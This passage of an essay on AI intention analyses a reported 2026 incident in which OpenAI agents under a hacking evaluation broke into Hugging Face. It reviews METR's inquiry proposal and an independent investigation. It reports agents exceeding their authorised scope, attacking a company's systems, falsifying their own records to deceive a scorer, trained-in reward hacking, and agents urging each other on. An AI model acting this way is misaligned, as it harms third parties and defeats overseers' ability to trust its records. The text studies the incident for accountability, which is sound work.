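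Overseers don't become the final authority on a system's intentions just because the system isn't. They can misread it, as Nim's trainers misread him, even when they all agree. Pippin's remark that people devise tests to expose hypocrites is more helpful to them than his view that recognition completes a deed, because a good test can produce a result its designers didn't expect.

### What an inquiry should establish

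Investigators can't run such tests without the right records and access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents usually lack the agents' chains of thought, because companies report voluntarily and the text may be sensitive. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to analyse the "root cause" of serious incidents, but the EU had not explained how.

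After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR proposed a fuller inquiry for the most serious incidents, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth. As The Decoder reports, it should establish what happened and how serious it was:

- which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards;
- how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident;
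- whether it actively tried to deceive people;
- whether different copies worked together;
- whether it would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

It should also look for causes:

- whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour;
- whether the behaviour appeared suddenly or unexpectedly;
- whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with the causes.

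An investigator could answer some of these questions largely from good records. The question about worse behaviour concerns a disposition, so records of the incident can't settle it alone. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial inquiries to give the public the basic facts.

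METR writes about the "motives" behind an agent's misbehaviour and how they arose in training. This is closer to Davidson's view than to Pippin's, because it treats a motive as something that has causes and helps to produce the deed. An investigator who shared Pippin's doubts could still use nearly all of the list. She could ask what the agent would have done in other circumstances and how training had shaped it, without supposing that a separate inner state caused the attack. But she would still have to consider causes, because a developer who wants to stop the behaviour has to change whatever produces it.

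The inquiry that followed was narrower than METR's proposal. Redwood Research, which took part, says the agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. METR's August 2026 account says that earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope. The investigators could therefore study what the agents seemed to be trying to do in that week of July, but could not trace those apparent aims back through the agents' training or check whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

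## A test case: what the agents that broke into Hugging Face were after

By 13 July 2026, Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its systems, and many of the agents had already stopped running. Over the next six weeks, people gave several different accounts of what the agents had been after. Because the agents' part in the attack was already over, this is an unusually clear test of whether later interpretations can change an intention.

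### From unknown attacker to exam cheat

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company didn't know which model the agents ran on. It wrote of an "attacker" and a "campaign", and it told the police, as a company would if it thought a person had targeted it. It gave no motive, but it said it had separated the real damage from "decoy activity", which implies an intent to mislead. With hundreds of agents at work, some of the apparent decoys may have been only failed or duplicated efforts. Hugging Face also noted that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, and that expectation may have made it easier to see a deliberate campaign.

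On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. It had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. In each task, the agent has to use a specified software flaw to obtain a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had gone to Hugging Face to take the test's solutions.

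Many commentators repeated this explanation. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, said the next day that the model broke in to cheat by stealing the answers. Commentators disagreed about who or what was to blame. The headline of Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* blamed the models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* pointed to familiar human lapses, such as failing to isolate systems that run untrusted code. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presented the case as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people give them.

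Most of the agents seem to have been trying to get a passing mark, so "went rogue" isn't quite right, because it suggests that they had abandoned their task. But their instructions said that an agent would fail if it didn't use the specified flaw, so breaking into another company was no part of the task. Axios' description, which suggests that they took the task too seriously, therefore isn't quite right either.

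Two further accounts appeared on 26 August, from groups that had worked with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the *scorer* (the program that marked their attempts) worked, and that stealing solutions mattered less. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident.

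### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
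7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and wrote. By the second visit they had about 285, but these covered only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI then provided many more, for a total of about 1,300. To check how complete this set was, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and could identify a likely sender for nearly all of them. They did not discover until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

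Wijk and colleagues could not question the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model had also taken part in the attack, which is a reason to be cautious about its analysis.

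GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent gave a malicious submission an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They also found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to find.

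OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues accepted no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

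### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives that each agent expressed in its transcript, and most agents had more than one:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
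| Access or equipment that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but better evidence supports the general conclusion.

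Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for not using the specified flaw. Many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag.

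Suppose a pupil has the right answer to an exam question but can't show any working, because a misprint has made the question impossible. She breaks into the school office to find out how the examiner awards marks, and a caretaker who catches her naturally assumes that she came for the answers. Many of the agents seem to have been in her position, and OpenAI first explained the break-in as an attempt to get the answers.

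This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose, although nobody set it up deliberately. The agents carried on after they had the flag, so getting it can't have been a sufficient reason for the attack. Some of them may still have wanted a legitimate solution to copy. Wijk and colleagues accept that this motive was often hard to separate from curiosity about the scorer, because records of earlier attempts might have helped with both. Anscombe's question "why?" helps to show how the two motives could be related. An agent might have looked for other agents' solutions to see what the scorer accepted, and wanted to know that in order to pass. In that case, OpenAI's explanation would be incomplete but not false.

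One agent's behaviour provides some further evidence. It had organised much of the earlier effort to fool the scorer, and it hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also run the software that the agents had to attack. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face. One would expect this if it had wanted that connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

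OpenAI's word "hyperfocused" describes some of the agents poorly. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information that could only help others. Wijk and colleagues call this altruism, but some of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agents may also have helped out of habit rather than concern for others, since OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks and thinks this habit carried over to tasks they should have done alone.

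### Whether they knew it was wrong

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server", meaning the software in the exercise. Wijk and colleagues found many such statements when they searched a sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts. They saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. This makes it unlikely that the agents had merely misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

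Some agents hesitated. One considered the ethical objection but decided to continue, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Another stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, but carried on after a fellow agent told it to go ahead. It called this message an "authorization", although the other agent had no more authority than it did. People, too, sometimes do wrong because everyone around them treats it as normal.

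Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that recognised another's activity as malicious and decided to have nothing to do with it. OpenAI reports that some agents "walked away", including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had already been in contact with the others for several hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

The refusals show that joining in was not inevitable for agents of this kind, but not why these few behaved differently. An agent that refuses may care about the victim, or may just have seen fewer of the others' arguments. None of the agents told a human what was happening. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

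The agents tried to falsify their records, and in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, their written reasons for doing so always concerned the automated scorer. The researchers found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its technical report. The agents did often try to get past automated security checks, but they don't seem to have tried to disguise their chains of thought, even though a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen those too. This makes the chains of thought somewhat better evidence of motive, because an agent that expected its reasons to count against it would have had cause to hide them.

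### Whether the intention changed or only its description

If other people's responses determined what the agents intended, the agents would have intended to steal solutions in July, when most people believed OpenAI's explanation. In August, readers who accepted the new report would have given them a different intention, and at the same time readers who preferred OpenAI's account would have given them the old one. Nothing about the agents had changed, so it is much simpler to say that people had revised their description of the agents.

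Pippin would presumably agree, since he denies that later interpreters create an intention. But a defender of the content reading might say that interpretation was incomplete in July, and that only the final account counts. This doesn't explain why the August account should be better. Wijk and colleagues preferred it because of what the agents had done and written before 14 July, including that many carried on after they had the flag. If GPT-5.6 Sol turns out to have mislabelled most of the motives, the investigators' account will have been wrong, but it won't have changed what the agents were after.

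The agents may not all have been after the same thing, though. About 700 took part, and they had different tasks, information and reasons for joining. "The agents wanted to understand the scorer" is at best true of most of them, just as "the crowd wanted bread" might be true of most people in a riot even if some came to steal shoes.

Other agents may have had no definite aim. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped only to find something interesting to share. Many then took on whatever role was available. In such cases, the other agents' messages may well have helped settle what a new arrival was trying to do, as the husband's laugh helped settle whether his wife's remark was a joke. New arrivals acted on those messages during the attack, but journalists and investigators wrote afterwards, so their accounts had no such effect.

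### The scorer that didn't exist

The agents were wrong about how OpenAI marked the test. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI used no scorer that read transcripts. An agent with the flag could have got full marks by handing it in. The agents spent days trying to deceive a reader that didn't exist, and OpenAI says the deception did not improve their scores.

This is a problem for Pippin's claim that the woman who wants to become Napoleon has only a fantasy of intending it, because nothing she could do would bring it about. The agents couldn't have deceived a scorer that wasn't there, so if Pippin's condition concerns what is really possible, they too had only a fantasy of intending to deceive it. Yet this aim explains why they didn't simply submit the flag, and it led hundreds of agents to attack a company, just as an intention normally would.

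Pippin could answer that the agents intended something else that was possible, such as passing the test. They did intend that, but it doesn't explain why they went on to Hugging Face. An agent that only wanted to pass, and knew how OpenAI marked the test, would have handed in the flag and stopped. To explain what these agents did, we have to mention the check they believed existed.

A better version of the condition would depend on what the agent knows or could reasonably be expected to know. The woman has every reason to realise that she can't become Napoleon. The agents had read a paper and published code describing the check that worried them, and had no easy way to discover that OpenAI had left it out, so their mistake was reasonable. This version also gives the right answer about the wobbly circle on the blackboard and about the mathematicians who tried to square the circle.

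The case also separates an intention from its uptake more clearly than most human examples do. Suppose a man writes his aunt a letter lying about how he spent her money, not knowing that she died the week before. He intended to deceive her, although she will never read the letter. If his cousins find it, they may reasonably wonder what he has been telling them. Similarly, nobody could respond to the deception as the agents had planned, but OpenAI has good reason to worry about systems that would attempt it. A record that can fool an automated scorer may also fool a person who relies on it.

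### Whether they would have done worse

The agreement with OpenAI also left out METR's question about whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Even a perfect interpretation of the attack might not answer it. Suppose everyone agrees that an agent broke into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer and knew that it had no permission. The agent might have been willing to do anything that improved its chances of passing, or it might have been willing to take data but not to destroy anything or hurt anyone. Everything it did in July could fit either description.

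Some evidence suggests that there were limits to what the agents would do. One agent realised it could shut down computers that Hugging Face was using. It held back because of the ethical risk, but went on using its stolen access. Another considered emailing a real person to ask for access to some data. It asked the other agents for consent, and didn't send the email after one of them objected that this would be manipulating someone. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that objected probably took part in the attack.

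These examples are mildly reassuring, but we don't know how much the agents would have gained by going further. If shutting down the computers wouldn't have helped the first agent to pass, it gave up nothing by holding back. We would learn more from a case in which an agent could pass only by destroying something valuable and refused. Also, many of the agents in the attack stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, so we can't tell from their transcripts what they would have tried next.

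The way the models were trained doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier exercise in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This helps explain why the agents looked for forbidden shortcuts, but a tendency to take shortcuts may or may not extend to doing serious harm.

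OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that OpenAI provides to customers, so the disposition depends heavily on the circumstances. But the experiment only identified conditions that make an attack less likely, and overseers also need to know which conditions would make one worse. Testers could investigate this by giving the same model harder choices in a properly sealed environment, with more at stake than a passing mark. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available for such tests, but it made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI has switched off and would have to switch back on before testing.
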